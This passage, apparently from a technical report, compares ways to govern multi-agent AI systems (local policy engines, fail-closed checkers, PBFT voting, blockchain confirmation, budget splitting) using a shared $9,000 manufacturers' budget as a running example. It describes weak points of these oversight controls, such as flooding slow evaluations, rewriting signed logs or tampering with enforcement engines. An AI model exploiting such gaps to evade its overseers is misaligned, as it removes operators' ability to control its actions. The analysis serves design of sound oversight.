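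One remedy is to store decisions and reuse them, provided the system discards them as soon as permissions change. Another is to give low-risk calls a quick check and save the full evaluation for the rest. An attacker could then swamp the slower, full evaluation by getting agents to make many borderline requests.

Checks by a language model can take longer still. *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?* (Caldeira and Banerjee, 2025) reports an experiment comparing three ways of supervising a team of agents. The team answered 50 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia. One agent classified the question, a second retrieved information and drafted an answer, and a third condensed it.

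Under central governance, the system checked the final answer once. Under distributed governance, each agent checked its own output as soon as it finished, and if the output failed, the agent tried again or stopped. The hybrid system decided when to check according to its confidence. Language models judged the outputs in these checks and gave most of the final scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| | Central | Distributed | Hybrid |
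|---|---|---|---|
| Average runtime per question | 22.0 seconds | 102.4 seconds | 20.87 seconds |
| Transparency | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Task completion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Answer relevancy | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The distributed system took nearly five times as long as the central one, which Caldeira and Banerjee attribute to repeated checks and retries. They suggest that the hybrid was slightly faster than the central system because it skipped checks when its confidence in the retrieved information was high.

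Each agent checked itself, which is closer to local control, though with a language model in place of written rules. The agents didn't vote, judge one another's work or exchange messages to reach agreement, so the extra 80 seconds isn't the time consensus takes. The experiment bears on consensus only indirectly. If validators had to consult language models before voting, each vote would include that kind of delay as well as the time needed to agree, although validators could at least run their checks in parallel.

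The transparency score may favour agents that keep checking themselves, because it measured how clearly agents explained their reasoning and use of tools, and self-checking produces more explanation to score. Caldeira and Banerjee recommend both distributed and hybrid systems for work that needs an audit trail, but their hybrid scored no better than the central system. They also describe distributed governance as more fault-tolerant, although they didn't test this by making any agent fail. The task involved answering questions, so the experiment couldn't show which arrangement is best at stopping a harmful action.

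### What it costs to check every action

Oswal and Cadeddu are unusually open about the delay their design adds. They give no measured latencies and state that the paper is not an evaluation, but they explain which steps take time. Before an agent can act, its request has to cross the network, the engine has to evaluate the rules, and the system has to save a record.

The signed log can create a queue. Each entry depends on the one before it, so the system has to finish one entry before starting the next. Suppose an entry takes 10 milliseconds and the 30 agents in the manufacturers' group share one log. At their combined average rate of 15 actions a second, the log is busy only 15% of the time. But if all 30 act at once, the last one waits 300 milliseconds.

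The system could answer the agent once it has safely stored the request in a queue, and sign the log entry a moment later. Oswal and Cadeddu treat this as a security decision, because until the entry is signed, someone with access to the queue could change the record without leaving evidence. Each firm could also keep its own log, which would shorten the queue but leave no agreed order of events across firms.

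The sidecars are reportedly the biggest obstacle to adoption, because every governed agent needs one and has to be deployed differently. A governed agent also takes several times as much code as an ungoverned one, though later agents can reuse most of it.

### Failing closed

A system fails closed if it refuses actions when it can't reach the checker. Oswal and Cadeddu defend failing closed, arguing that a control that lets everything through during an outage works only when nothing is wrong. Such a control would also make knocking out the checker an obvious first step for attackers.

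An outage of the governance system also stops every agent it governs. A checker that is available 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. If the three manufacturers shared one, a ten-minute failure would block 9,000 actions. The checker therefore has to be as reliable as the most critical work that depends on it.

Prakash and colleagues instead assumed in their hospital simulation that agents would keep working during an outage while the central system became worse at detecting problems. Failing closed avoids those missed problems by stopping the work. The better choice depends on what the agents are doing. A purchasing agent may miss a day's discount if it is paused, while pausing an agent in a hospital could delay something a patient needs.

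Refusing an action isn't always safe. If an agent has ordered the same truckload of cardboard twice, it needs to cancel one order, and a system that has failed closed will refuse the cancellation too. A firm could allow cancellations during an outage, but it would have to define that exception in advance and make sure nobody could abuse it.

Putting the engine next to the agent limits the damage from a crash. If each of the 30 agents has its own engine and its own copy of the rules, a crash stops only one agent. Advocates of consensus demand that there be no single point of failure, but that demand can also support local control. However, a separate copy can go out of date. An engine that has lost its connection won't learn that an operator has withdrawn a permission, and if it refuses every action until it reconnects, it depends on the network again.

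Failing closed also can't help when the checker is reachable but broken. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a verification component that checked no records for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. Its status was based on the absence of errors, and it produced no errors because it did no work. A second organisation that regularly checked the same records might have noticed sooner, which is an argument for involving more than one party.

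### When a check inside the agent is enough

The simplest arrangement is to run the check inside the agent's own program, which needs no network call or sidecar. Oswal and Cadeddu consider this faster, and sufficient if the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, stays within one organisation's trust boundary and deals with no outside parties, and if nobody else will need proof of what it did.

Otherwise they regard it as the weakest option, because the check can fail along with the agent and the same team controls both. That team could loosen a rule to meet a deadline, and outsiders would have little reason to trust its account of what happened.

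Agents with different owners fail the second condition by definition, and usually the third. The fastest kind of check therefore best suits the companies that least need shared governance. At a minimum, each manufacturer would need its own engine, and the other two would need some way to verify that engine's work.

A separate engine still leaves one party in charge of each decision. Tallam concedes that an attacker who took over the engine would control everything it decides. Auditors could detect this by rerunning past decisions, unless the attacker had also corrupted the log. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing system could similarly rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone who had kept an earlier copy could prove it. The partners can protect themselves by collecting signed records and comparing them later, but the action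 will already have happened.

A local engine also can't count a purchase that hasn't been reported to it, so the two simultaneous $80 purchases could still exceed the group's limit. Most of the group's 54,000 actions an hour don't raise this problem. For example, an agent's own firm usually has the facts needed to decide whether the agent may message a particular supplier or change a delivery date.

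## How long agreement takes, and how fast agents act

A vote would catch the second $80 purchase, but critics of consensus say voting is too slow for checking individual actions. Some advocates of blockchains partly agree. Xu, who wants agents to trade with one another on a blockchain, notes that AI systems decide in milliseconds, while blockchain consensus "operates on second-to-minute timescales."

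Xu's examples make the gap between agent speed and consensus speed look wider than it is for agents that run on language models. They include vision software that processes 60 frames a second and trading algorithms that act within microseconds. Tallam estimates that a language-model agent takes roughly a tenth of a second to several seconds per action. Consensus times vary just as much, because the system may be four machines in one building or a public blockchain with validators around the world.

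The useful measure is decision latency, the time from when an agent proposes an action to a binding yes or no. In a vote, this includes the time spent sending messages, waiting for the next round or block to start, and running the validators' own checks.

### Why surviving one liar takes four validators

Most discussions of voting with dishonest participants start from PBFT, a protocol that Castro and Liskov designed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999). Earlier methods either assumed that messages always arrive on time or were too slow to use. Liskov's *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* describes PBFT as an extension of a 1980s protocol from the same group, which could tolerate crashes but not dishonest participants.

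Surviving crashes takes fewer validators. If one of three validators stops, the other two still form a majority and can carry on. In general, a group needs 2f+1 validators to survive f crashes.

Lies raise the number to 3f+1. Suppose there are n validators and up to f of them are faulty. The group can't wait for all n to answer, because the faulty ones may stay silent, so it has to decide after n − f answers. But the missing validators might be honest and merely slow, in which case all f liars are among those that answered. The honest answers, of which there are then n − 2f, have to outnumber the f false ones:

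n − 2f > f, so n > 3f

Four validators can tolerate one liar because the group waits for three answers, and two honest ones outvote the false one. A group of three can wait for only two answers, and if they conflict, nobody can tell which is false. A group can manage with fewer validators only if it can count on messages arriving by a known deadline.

This creates a problem for the three manufacturers. If each runs one validator, the system can keep working when one firm goes offline, but not when one acts dishonestly. Buying more machines doesn't help, because at least one firm will always own a third or more of them, and PBFT works only if dishonest firms control less than a third of the validators. The firms could add a fourth independent party, such as an auditor or a trade association. They could instead require unanimity, which would prevent a dishonest firm from pushing a purchase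 through but would let any firm block every purchase by staying silent.

### The vote, message by message

Suppose the manufacturers bring in an auditor and run four validators. The group has spent $8,900, and an agent proposes the first of the two $80 purchases. PBFT handles it in five steps:

1. The agent sends the purchase to the validator that is currently the leader.
2. The leader gives it a place in the sequence, say number 57, and sends this proposal to the other three. Castro and Liskov call this phase "pre-prepare".
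3. Each of the three checks the proposal and tells all the others that it accepts it ("prepare"). A validator moves on once 2f+1 validators, including the leader and itself, back the same purchase for number 57. With four validators, that means three.
4. Each validator that has reached this point tells all the others ("commit") and waits for 2f+1 matching messages.
5. The validator adds $80 to the total and replies to the agent. The agent accepts the answer when f+1 validators have sent the same one, because at least one of them must be honest.

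The prepare phase protects against a leader that tells some validators that number 57 belongs to one purchase and tells the rest that it belongs to the other. Each purchase would need backing from three of the four validators. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so at least one honest validator would have to back both purchases for the same number, which an honest validator won't do.

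The commit phase protects the decision if the leader then fails. By its end, enough honest validators have recorded which purchase is number 57 that a new leader can't reassign the number. The second purchase becomes number 58, and every honest validator rejects it because it would take the total to $9,060.

In the prepare and commit phases, almost every validator sends a message to every other one, so the number of messages grows with the square of the number of validators. With n validators, one decision takes one request, n − 1 proposals, (n − 1)² prepare messages, n(n − 1) commit messages and n replies, for a total of 2n² − n + 1 messages.

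| Validators | Byzantine faults survived | Messages per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 29 |
| 10 | 3 | 191 |
| 31 | 10 | 1,892 |
| 100 | 33 | 19,901 |

If the manufacturers put all 15 of their actions a second to a vote, four validators would exchange 435 messages a second, and 31 validators would exchange 28,380. Validators can reduce this traffic by voting on several actions at once.

Agreement also stops if the leader crashes or stays silent, and resumes only after the other validators reach a time limit and replace it. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, the role of leader passes to the next validator in a fixed order. If the validators wait 2 seconds before replacing the leader, any action caught in the failure takes at least that long, even if all the machines are in the same room. Since each of the manufacturers' agents acts every 2 seconds, all 30 would be waiting by then.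 A shorter limit would speed up recovery, but the validators would then sometimes replace an honest leader because of a brief network problem.

A dishonest leader can do damage without being replaced. It can hold each request until just before the time limit, which slows every agent in the group. It also chooses the order of requests. If the two $80 purchases arrive together and one belongs to the leader's own firm, the leader can put that one first. The vote ensures only that everyone sees the same order, which may still be unfair.

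### Five messages, near and far

A PBFT decision takes five message delays from request to reply, one for each step. If the agent and all the validators are in one region and a message takes 1 millisecond, the decision takes about 5 milliseconds. If they are on different continents and a message takes 70 milliseconds, it takes about 350 milliseconds. These figures exclude computing time.

Five milliseconds is far longer than the hundredth of a millisecond or so that Tallam's local engine took to evaluate its rules, but few users of a language-model agent would notice it. Castro and Liskov used the protocol to run a shared file system on several machines, and found that in normal operation it was only 3% slower than the standard version without such protection. The slowdown was small partly because the protocol used its slowest cryptography only when something went wrong. The 3% doesn't include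 the time taken to replace a leader.

Putting all the validators in one data centre saves time, but one power cut would then stop them all. To survive the loss of a whole site, the group can have no more than f validators at any one site. A decision needs 2f+1 votes, so every decision needs validators from at least three sites. The sites might be three cities a few milliseconds apart, which would protect against a fire or a local power cut while adding little delay. If the firms want validators on different continents, perhaps so that no one government can shut the system down, every decision takes hundreds of milliseconds.

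Optimised protocols save a step or two, but a validator on another continent still has to receive a request and send back a reply. At 70 milliseconds each way, that takes 140 milliseconds.

### What no protocol can guarantee

These figures assume that the network is behaving normally. In 1985 the computer scientists Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if there is no upper limit on how long a message may take, and even one machine might crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the others will ever reach a decision.

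A crashed machine and a slow one look the same from outside. If the others wait for a silent machine, they may wait forever. If they go ahead without it, its message may arrive later and conflict with what they decided. Protocols that use random choices can make an endless delay extremely unlikely, but they still can't guarantee an answer by a particular time.

Real networks deliver most messages promptly, with occasional periods of long delay. Designers model this as partial synchrony, the assumption that after some unknown point, delays stay below a limit. PBFT needs this assumption only to make progress. Honest validators never approve conflicting decisions, however late messages arrive, so Castro and Liskov describe the protocol as safe on the internet in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*. During a long delay, an agent that asks for approval may get no answer,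 but it won't get a wrong one. If it can't act without approval, it is blocked, just as it would be if a local checker failed closed.

The CAP theorem concerns network splits, in which machines on one side can't reach those on the other. During a split, a system can't guarantee both consistency (every answer reflects the latest agreed record) and availability (every working machine still answers). Eric Brewer proposed the theorem in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it two years later.

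Suppose a cable fails and leaves two of the manufacturers' four validators on each side. Neither side can reach the three votes it needs, so the group can't approve anything. If the break isolates only one firm, the other three validators carry on. The isolated firm's 10 agents lose 3,000 actions in ten minutes if every action needs a vote. The designers could instead let both sides keep answering requests. Each side might then approve an $80 purchase based on the old total of $8,900, and the two purchases together would make the group overspend.

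A firm that can't reach a single shared gateway also has to stop or guess. The validators' advantage is that the group can keep working after losing any one of them.

### Voting over a real network

In *SWARM+*, Thareja, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) timed agents that voted over a real network. Each agent represented some computing capacity, and the agents voted on which of them should take each job from a shared pool of scientific work. This is job allocation rather than governance, but the voting has three phases modelled on PBFT. The agents trust one another and the system handles only crashes, so a simple majority is enough.

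The experiments used 30 virtual machines at three American sites. In one arrangement all the agents voted together. In the other, coordinators first voted on which group should take a job, and the agents in that group then voted on which of them would do it.

| Agents and arrangement | Average time to assign a job, one site | Three sites |
|---|---|---|
| 30, all voting together | 2.79 seconds | 5.77 seconds |
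| 30, in groups | 0.93 seconds | 1.19 seconds |
| 110, in groups | 1.01 seconds | 3.77 seconds |

When 90 agents all voted together, they completed about half their jobs. With 110 agents, they completed none, because competing proposals pushed each vote past a 60-second limit, and the vote then had to restart.

Groups solved most of that problem, but with 250 agents in 25 groups, there were enough coordinators to slow agreement again, and the average time rose to about 25 seconds. Thareja and colleagues recommend keeping every group to ten members or fewer. That advice is safer for agents that trust one another than for agents with rival owners. Under PBFT's rule, 110 validators voting together can tolerate 36 liars, but a group of ten can tolerate only three, so an attacker could control one group's decisions with far fewer agents.

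Network delay, which grows with distance, did more harm than lost messages. When Thareja and colleagues added 25 milliseconds to each network hop, the 110-agent system completed only 341 of its 2,188 jobs (16%). The extra delay accumulated over successive rounds and triggered timeouts that restarted the votes. With 1% of messages lost, 82% of jobs were still completed. Longer timeouts might have allowed many of the delayed jobs to finish, but the system would then have taken longer to detect a crash.

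These times are much longer than sending the messages should take. Ten agents at one site took 0.34 seconds per job, about 70 times the 5 milliseconds that five local messages would take. The agents also had to work out which of them could run each job and settle competing bids, and the software added a lot of time. With ten agents spread across sites, an earlier version of the system averaged 40 seconds per job and the new version took 1.2 seconds, mainly because Thareja and colleagues replaced the messaging software and stored the results of repeated calculations. Delays in a voting system may therefore have little to do with the voting.

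After the researchers killed about 18 of the 110 agents, the rest still completed 97.8% of the jobs, partly because the quorum shrinks as agents disappear. A shrinking quorum would be risky for enforcing a spending limit. Suppose a network split divides ten agents into two groups of five, and each group keeps its own working copy of the database of live agents. Each group would count five live agents, set its quorum at three and go on making decisions. With computing jobs, two computers might run the same job and waste some electricity, but two halves of a purchasing group would spend the same money twice.

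### Waiting for the next block

Blockchains usually collect transactions into blocks and add blocks at intervals, so an agent may have to wait for the next block even if the validators agree instantly.

*Agent-OSI* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of wait in a system that lets one agent pay another for a service. The buyer's agent asks for something, such as an image, and the seller's agent replies with a signed price. The buyer locks the payment in a smart contract, and the seller starts work only after the blockchain confirms it. The payment therefore delays the action much as a permission check would.

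Across 100 trials, the median payment confirmation time was about 1,820 milliseconds. Generating the image took 4,122 milliseconds and the agents' messages to each other took only 30–35, so confirmation made up about 30% of the total. When the seller returned only a small piece of data, confirmation took the same time but made up 98% of the total. Xu and colleagues conclude that payments for simple, frequent tool use would need to be settled in batches or afterwards.

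The blockchain was a test program on a local machine, set to produce a block every 2 seconds, and the agents ran alongside it. Almost all of the 1,820 milliseconds must have been the wait for the next block, and the figure does not measure how long validators take to agree. A payment sent at a random moment would wait 1 second on average. The wait may have been longer here because the trials ran one after another, so each payment was sent soon after a block had closed. Xu and colleagues call these conditions favourable and expect a public blockchain spread over a wide area to be slower.

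For the manufacturers, waiting 1.82 seconds for confirmation before each action would nearly double the time a job takes. An agent that acts every 2 seconds finishes a 200-action task in 400 seconds. The delays would add 364 seconds, for a total of 764.

Capacity would also be tight. With 500 agents running, the test system handled about 40 transactions a second. Each paid job needed two transactions, one to lock the money and one to release it, so the system could complete about 20 jobs a second. The manufacturers' average of 15 actions a second would be within that limit, but if all 30 agents acted at once, the last would wait about a second and a half, on top of the confirmation time. Xu and colleagues expect batching or a faster chain to raise the limit.

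### Waiting for the voters to make up their minds

In TRUST, where a committee of auditors votes on sensitive actions, preparing and checking the material takes up most of an audit's time. Huang and colleagues break down a typical audit as follows.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Splitting the reasoning into pieces | 2.1 |
| Choosing auditors | 0.3 |
| Sending them the material | 1.5 |
| Checks by ordinary programs | 0.1 |
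| Checks by language models | 3.0 |
| Counting the votes | 0.2 |
| Finalising the result | 0.4 |

The steps add up to 7.6 seconds, although the paper gives the total as 7.5. Huang and colleagues estimate that a single central judge would take about 5.2 seconds, so the committee would take a little over 2 seconds longer. If a human expert takes part, the total rises to between 60 and 300 seconds. That range looks optimistic, because they elsewhere allow up to 24 hours for audits with human review.

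These numbers look like estimates. The table comes without a description of any test, and 3 seconds is the midpoint of the 1-to-5-second range the paper gives for language-model auditors in general.

The table also leaves out the two voting windows, one for submitting hidden votes and one for revealing them. Each must stay open long enough for a slow but honest auditor to respond. If each window lasted 5 seconds and the language models did their checking during the first, the audit would take about 14.6 seconds instead of 7.6. Huang and colleagues also plan to record final verdicts on Ethereum's main blockchain, and 0.4 seconds for that step seems inconsistent with Xu's "second-to-minute timescales".

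In a separate test of agents' actions, Huang and colleagues ran agents on two standard sets of practice tasks, WebArena and AgentBench, with and without requiring TRUST to approve sensitive actions. Harmful actions fell from 8.2% to 0.4%, and the average delay rose by only 340 milliseconds. If that is an average over all actions and each vote took 7.5 seconds, only about one action in 22 can have gone to a vote. The result therefore supports voting on a few dangerous actions, such as deleting files or sending money, but provides little evidence about voting on every action. Huang and colleagues consider the system too slow for uses that need an answer in under a second, such as real-time trading.

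### Public blockchains, rollups and chains for agents

On many public blockchains, an agent waits first for its transaction to appear in a block and then for finality, when the record becomes irreversible. An agent could reasonably reserve a few boxes of stock once the transaction is in a block, but a supplier about to ship $8,000 of goods should wait for finality. In PBFT there is no second wait, because a decision is final as soon as the vote succeeds.

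A rollup shortens the wait for a first confirmation. Rollups are faster chains that process transactions themselves and post summaries to a slower main chain. Xu cites Optimism and Arbitrum as rollups with blocks less than a second apart, which may be fast enough for some agents. Algithami sees rollups as the practical place for frequent, low-latency work, but warns that they add assumptions about finality and new security boundaries between chains. Some of the speed comes from trusting fewer parties, since an agent that acts on a rollup's first confirmation relies on whoever runs the rollup until the main chain has settled the record.

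Advocates reply that existing blockchains were built for people and payments, and that chains designed for agents will be faster. Xu's goal is millions of transactions a second, confirmation in under 100 milliseconds, and enough decentralisation that nobody has to trust a single operator. Xu admits that current designs give up at least one of the three.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes one such chain, which Ruan calls an Agent-Native Chain. It would record agents' identities, contracts and the outcomes of disputes, and eight types of smart contract would enforce the rules. Ruan distinguishes it from payment chains such as Ethereum and Solana by what it would govern, and doesn't present speed as its main advantage. But the design requires an independent check before any irreversible action, so its usefulness for frequent actions would depend heavily on how quickly that check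 finished.

A purpose-built chain could reduce delay considerably by shortening the interval between blocks, since the 2 seconds in the Agent-OSI test was only a setting, and by using faster software, as SWARM+ did. Voting on actions in batches would let it handle more of them per second, but wouldn't speed up any single action and might delay some while the batch filled.

The delay caused by distance is harder to reduce. PBFT takes five message delays, so a 100-millisecond target leaves 20 milliseconds for each. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, which limits each message to about 4,000 kilometres, and indirect cable routes and network equipment would reduce that further. PBFT could often meet the target with validators in one country, but not with validators split between Europe and East Asia.

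### Which actions can wait

The table applies these delays to the manufacturers' 200-action task, on the assumption that the agent stops and waits for approval before every action.

| Check before each action | Added delay | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400 seconds |
| PBFT in one region (calculated) | 5 milliseconds | 401 seconds |
| PBFT between continents (calculated) | 350 milliseconds | 470 seconds |
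| SWARM+, 30 agents in groups at three sites (measured, for job allocation) | 1.19 seconds | 638 seconds |
| Agent-OSI, 2-second blocks (measured on a test chain) | 1.82 seconds | 764 seconds |
| TRUST without human experts (apparently estimated) | 7.5 seconds | 1,900 seconds |

The last two figures are too slow for a check on every action, and the SWARM+ figure probably is too. Four well-run validators in one region would be fast enough, adding a second to the whole task. Validators on different continents would make the task take about 18% longer. A firm might accept that delay to avoid having to trust its partners, but probably not for routine actions that its own engine could approve at once.

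The objection is strongest for actions that lose their value during the wait. If a freight company offers ten discounted slots to whoever asks first, an agent that needs 1.82 seconds for approval may lose all of them to agents that act without approval. The objection also applies to long chains of steps that each take a few milliseconds and can't start until the previous one has finished.

The objection that voting takes too long is much weaker for purchases from the shared budget. Suppose 5 of a task's 200 actions are purchases and only those go to a vote. The votes would add about 9 seconds to the task at 1.82 seconds each, or less than 40 at TRUST's 7.5 seconds. A supplier may take hours to confirm an order and days to deliver it, so even a human expert who needed five minutes to approve a large order would rarely delay delivery.

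## Hybrid designs that agree on the rules in advance and decide locally

The three manufacturers could vote on a rule once and let their agents' policy engines apply it thousands of times. In these hybrid designs, the parties agree on rules, identities and permissions together, and each policy engine checks actions against a local copy. Agents don't have to wait for a vote, but a copy can fall out of date, and some rules depend on what other agents are doing at that moment, which a local copy can't show.

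### Rare decisions on a chain, everyday answers from a cache

*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Jinliang Xu, 2026) describes a directory through which organisations can find and verify one another's agents and tools. Registrars check newcomers, a service called Root accepts and signs each listing, and discovery nodes answer searches. A committee is meant to decide who may run a registrar or a discovery node, and for which fields. Approval to list manufacturing agents, for example, would not allow an operator to list medical ones.

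The committee's decisions to authorise, suspend or revoke an operator go on a blockchain, because they are rare and important and should be hard to rewrite. Listings and searches happen far more often, so Xu keeps them off the chain. The directory's services read the committee's decisions from the chain through an indexer or a local cache. When a manufacturer's agent looks for a freight agent, a discovery node answers from its own index without a vote.

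An operator needs both an active status on the chain and a valid credential signed by Root. The committee can therefore remove an operator whose credential has not yet expired.

The chain covers only the companies that run the directory. It doesn't record what an individual agent may do, so the manufacturers would have to build their own version of it for spending permissions. They would still have to trust Root. Jinliang Xu concedes that an attacker who took over Root's signing system could produce listings that looked valid, even if the committee had voted carefully.

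### Matching the agreement to the data and the risk

An out-of-date copy does more harm for some facts than for others. An agent with old figures for response times may pick a slower provider, but an engine with an old list of permissions may let a dismissed agent go on spending money. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, therefore propose choosing the strength of agreement separately for each kind of data. A withdrawn permission may need strong consistency, meaning that every machine answers from the latest agreed state. Permissions can also be leases, which expire after a set time unless renewed. Updates to the descriptions of what each service does can reach some machines later than others.

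Sharma and Shah also sort decisions by risk. A local engine would decide on low-risk actions using cached rules, and consult a wider authority when an action has a high impact, crosses into another organisation's domain or is ambiguous. A cached permission would apply only to one version of the rules and one type of situation, and only until it expired. If the local engine can't reach the wider authority, it must not treat the lack of a reply as permission.

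An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes the same distinction between "fast paths" and "slow paths". Fast paths cover routine work within limits that someone has approved in advance and can withdraw, such as reading from an approved data source or taking a reversible step. Slow paths cover sensitive data, unfamiliar uses of tools and anything that affects external systems or users.

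That last category is too broad for the manufacturers because nearly every order, cancellation or message to a supplier affects an outside company. If half of the group's 54,000 actions an hour fell into it, 27,000 would take the slow path, which the article says should be rare. The firms would need a narrower test, such as whether a payment exceeds $400 or the supplier is new.

Neither source shows how well such tiers work. Sharma and Shah say they offer no large-scale evaluation, and the O'Reilly article gives no measurements to support its claim that checking every step becomes "exponentially expensive".

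### Rules that one machine can check alone

The tiers depend on how much damage an action could do. Another way to divide the work is by the information a machine needs to apply each rule. To apply "Never email customer data", it needs only the email and a way of recognising customer data, but to apply "Spend at most $9,000 together", it also needs the spending figures of 29 other agents.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, make this division explicit. They define each rule as a function of four inputs:

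π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. The paper then lists which inputs each of eight example rules uses, six of which appear here in plain words.

| Rule | Inputs |
|---|---|
| The agent's software must match its registered version | Agent |
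| A privacy check must come before any access to personal data | Path, action |
| The task must stop after a set number of steps | Path |
| A high-risk agent needs human approval before acting externally | Agent, path, action |
| An agent that has touched sensitive data may not send data outside | Path, action, shared record |
| An agent that has seen one side of an information barrier may not deal with the other | Agent, path, action, shared record |

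Only the last two rules in the table need the shared record, and the two rules left out of the table need only the agent. Kaptein and colleagues expect that most rules in practice won't need the shared record either, though they chose the examples themselves and report no experiments. Their shared record also belongs to one organisation with one policy engine, whereas the three manufacturers have no such engine.

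Needing information from elsewhere is not the same as needing a vote. Database researchers have worked out where the boundary lies. In 2010 the computer scientist Joseph Hellerstein proposed what became the CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", and Tom Ameloot, Frank Neven and Jan Van den Bussche proved a version of it the next year. As Hellerstein and Peter Alvaro put it in *Keeping CALM* (2020), machines can compute a consistent answer without coordination if and only if the problem is monotonic. A problem is monotonic if new facts can add to its answers but never take one back:

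if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T)

S is the set of facts a machine has now, T is a larger set it may have later, and P gives the answers that follow from a set of facts. The machines still send one another data, but they never have to stop and make sure that they have all of it.

Machines that share a $9,000 spending limit can detect an overspend without coordination, but they can't safely approve purchases using the same running total. If refunds are ignored, a machine that has seen $9,001 of purchases can report on its own that the group has overspent, because no later message can change that. A machine that has seen $8,900 of purchases would find room for another $80, but one late message about another purchase could make that wrong.

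A second test deals directly with rules. Peter Bailis and colleagues introduced it as invariant confluence in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems* (2014). Start from a state that obeys the rule, and let two machines make changes separately, each keeping to the rule. If merging their results always gives a state that obeys the rule, they need no coordination:

if I(D₁) and I(D₂), then I(D₁ ⊔ D₂)

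Here, I is the rule, D₁ and D₂ are the two machines' states, and ⊔ merges them. The spending rule fails the test because two machines can each approve one of the $80 purchases and stay under $9,000, but their merged total doesn't. The email rule passes because merging two histories that contain no forbidden email can't create one.

The result depends on the actions as well as the rule. Bailis and colleagues use the example of a bank balance that must not fall below zero, where deposits can go ahead anywhere but withdrawals can't. Similarly, a cancellation that returns money can't push the manufacturers' spending over the limit, so a local engine that has lost contact with the others can let an agent cancel a duplicate truckload of cardboard without breaking the spending rule. This gives the firms a principled way to choose which exceptions to allow in a system that otherwise fails closed.

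Bailis and colleagues applied the test to TPC-C, a standard database benchmark that imitates a wholesaler's order processing. Ten of its twelve rules passed. By coordinating only where necessary, they used 200 servers to process new orders at about 25 times the rate of earlier published results. Those were ordinary database transactions, and nobody knows what share of agents' rules would pass, but the result is encouraging because a wholesaler's business is so close to the manufacturers' own.

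### Thirty shares of $300

The spending rule fails the test only while all 30 agents draw on the same total. The firms can divide the $9,000 in advance, giving each agent a share of $300. If agent i has spent sᵢ and has a limit of Lᵢ, then:

sᵢ ≤ Lᵢ for every agent, and L₁ + L₂ + … + L₃₀ = $9,000

The group can't spend more than $9,000, whatever order the purchases come in and however slow the network is. The firms have split one rule that needs coordination into 30 separate rules, so each engine has to know only its own agent's spending and doesn't need to coordinate with the others.

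The idea goes back to Patrick O'Neil's *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), which was designed to let many long-running transactions draw on a heavily used total, such as the stock of a product, without each one locking it until it finished. Each transaction first reserves the quantity it might need, much as a buyer puts money in escrow. Later researchers spread the reserved amounts over several machines. In the early 1990s Daniel Barbará and Hector Garcia-Molina designed the demarcation protocol, which lets machines adjust their separate limits without breaking the overall rule.

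Suppose an agent needs to buy $500 of packaging and has spent nothing that day. It has to borrow $200 from a peer that still has at least that much left:

1. The borrower asks the peer for $200.
2. The peer lowers its own limit from $300 to $100 and saves the change.
3. The peer tells the borrower that it has done so.
4. The borrower raises its limit from $300 to $500 and makes the purchase.

The peer has to lower its limit before the borrower raises its own. Otherwise the total would briefly be $9,200, and the group could overspend. If the message in step 3 goes missing, the limits add up to $8,800 and nobody can use the missing $200 until the peer sends the message again, which is inconvenient but safe. Each loan also needs its own number, so that a borrower that receives the same message twice doesn't count the money twice.

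The request and reply add 2 milliseconds if each message takes 1 millisecond, and 140 milliseconds between continents, where each message takes 70. Only an agent that needs more than its share has to wait.

Borrowing gets harder as the money runs out. When $1,500 is left and spread evenly, each agent has $50, and one that wants to spend $500 has to borrow from nine others. Near the limit, something like the original problem returns. Suppose two agents hold the last $100, $50 each, and both want to make an $80 purchase. There is enough money for one purchase, but if each asks the other for $30 at the same moment and both agree, they swap $30 and neither can make its purchase, so they need a way to decide who goes first.

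The firms could reduce this fragmentation by dividing the budget into three shares of $3,000, one per firm. Each firm's gateway would keep a single total for its 10 agents to draw on, and if it went down, only those 10 agents would be unable to spend.

A theoretical result also explains why splitting works. In *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (2019), Rachid Guerraoui and colleagues measured how much agreement a payment system needs using a standard measure, the consensus number, which is the largest number of processes that can reach consensus with the help of a given shared object. They showed that the number is 1 when each account has a single owner, so transfers between such accounts require no consensus. If k processes can spend from the same account, the number rises to k. Splitting the $9,000 budget replaces one account that has 30 spenders with 30 accounts that have one spender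 each.

Only the owner can withdraw money from a single-owner account, so only the owner has to put the withdrawals in order. Payments from other people can arrive in any order because they only increase the balance.

A dishonest owner could still promise the same money twice. An agent with $200 left might tell each of two peers that its fourth loan is $200 to that peer. Guerraoui and colleagues prevent this with a secure broadcast, which stops a sender from getting two conflicting messages accepted. With four validators, for example, a borrower could wait until three had confirmed the loan, which rules out two conflicting loans for the same reason as in PBFT. This takes messages and time, but the validators don't need a leader or one agreed order for everyone's loans. If the dishonest agent confuses the validators and neither loan gets three confirmations, only its own account is stuck.

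None of this helps if a firm tampers with its engines to make them ignore the shares. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, states the conditions for a similar guarantee. Every route by which an agent can act must pass through a correct enforcement point, the signing keys must be safe, and the action carried out must be identical to the one checked. Each manufacturer controls its own engines, so its partners can't be sure that the first condition holds. They could ask a bank to issue 30 payment cards with a limit of $300 each. The bank would enforce the limits, but changing them for a loan would probably take longer than 2 milliseconds.

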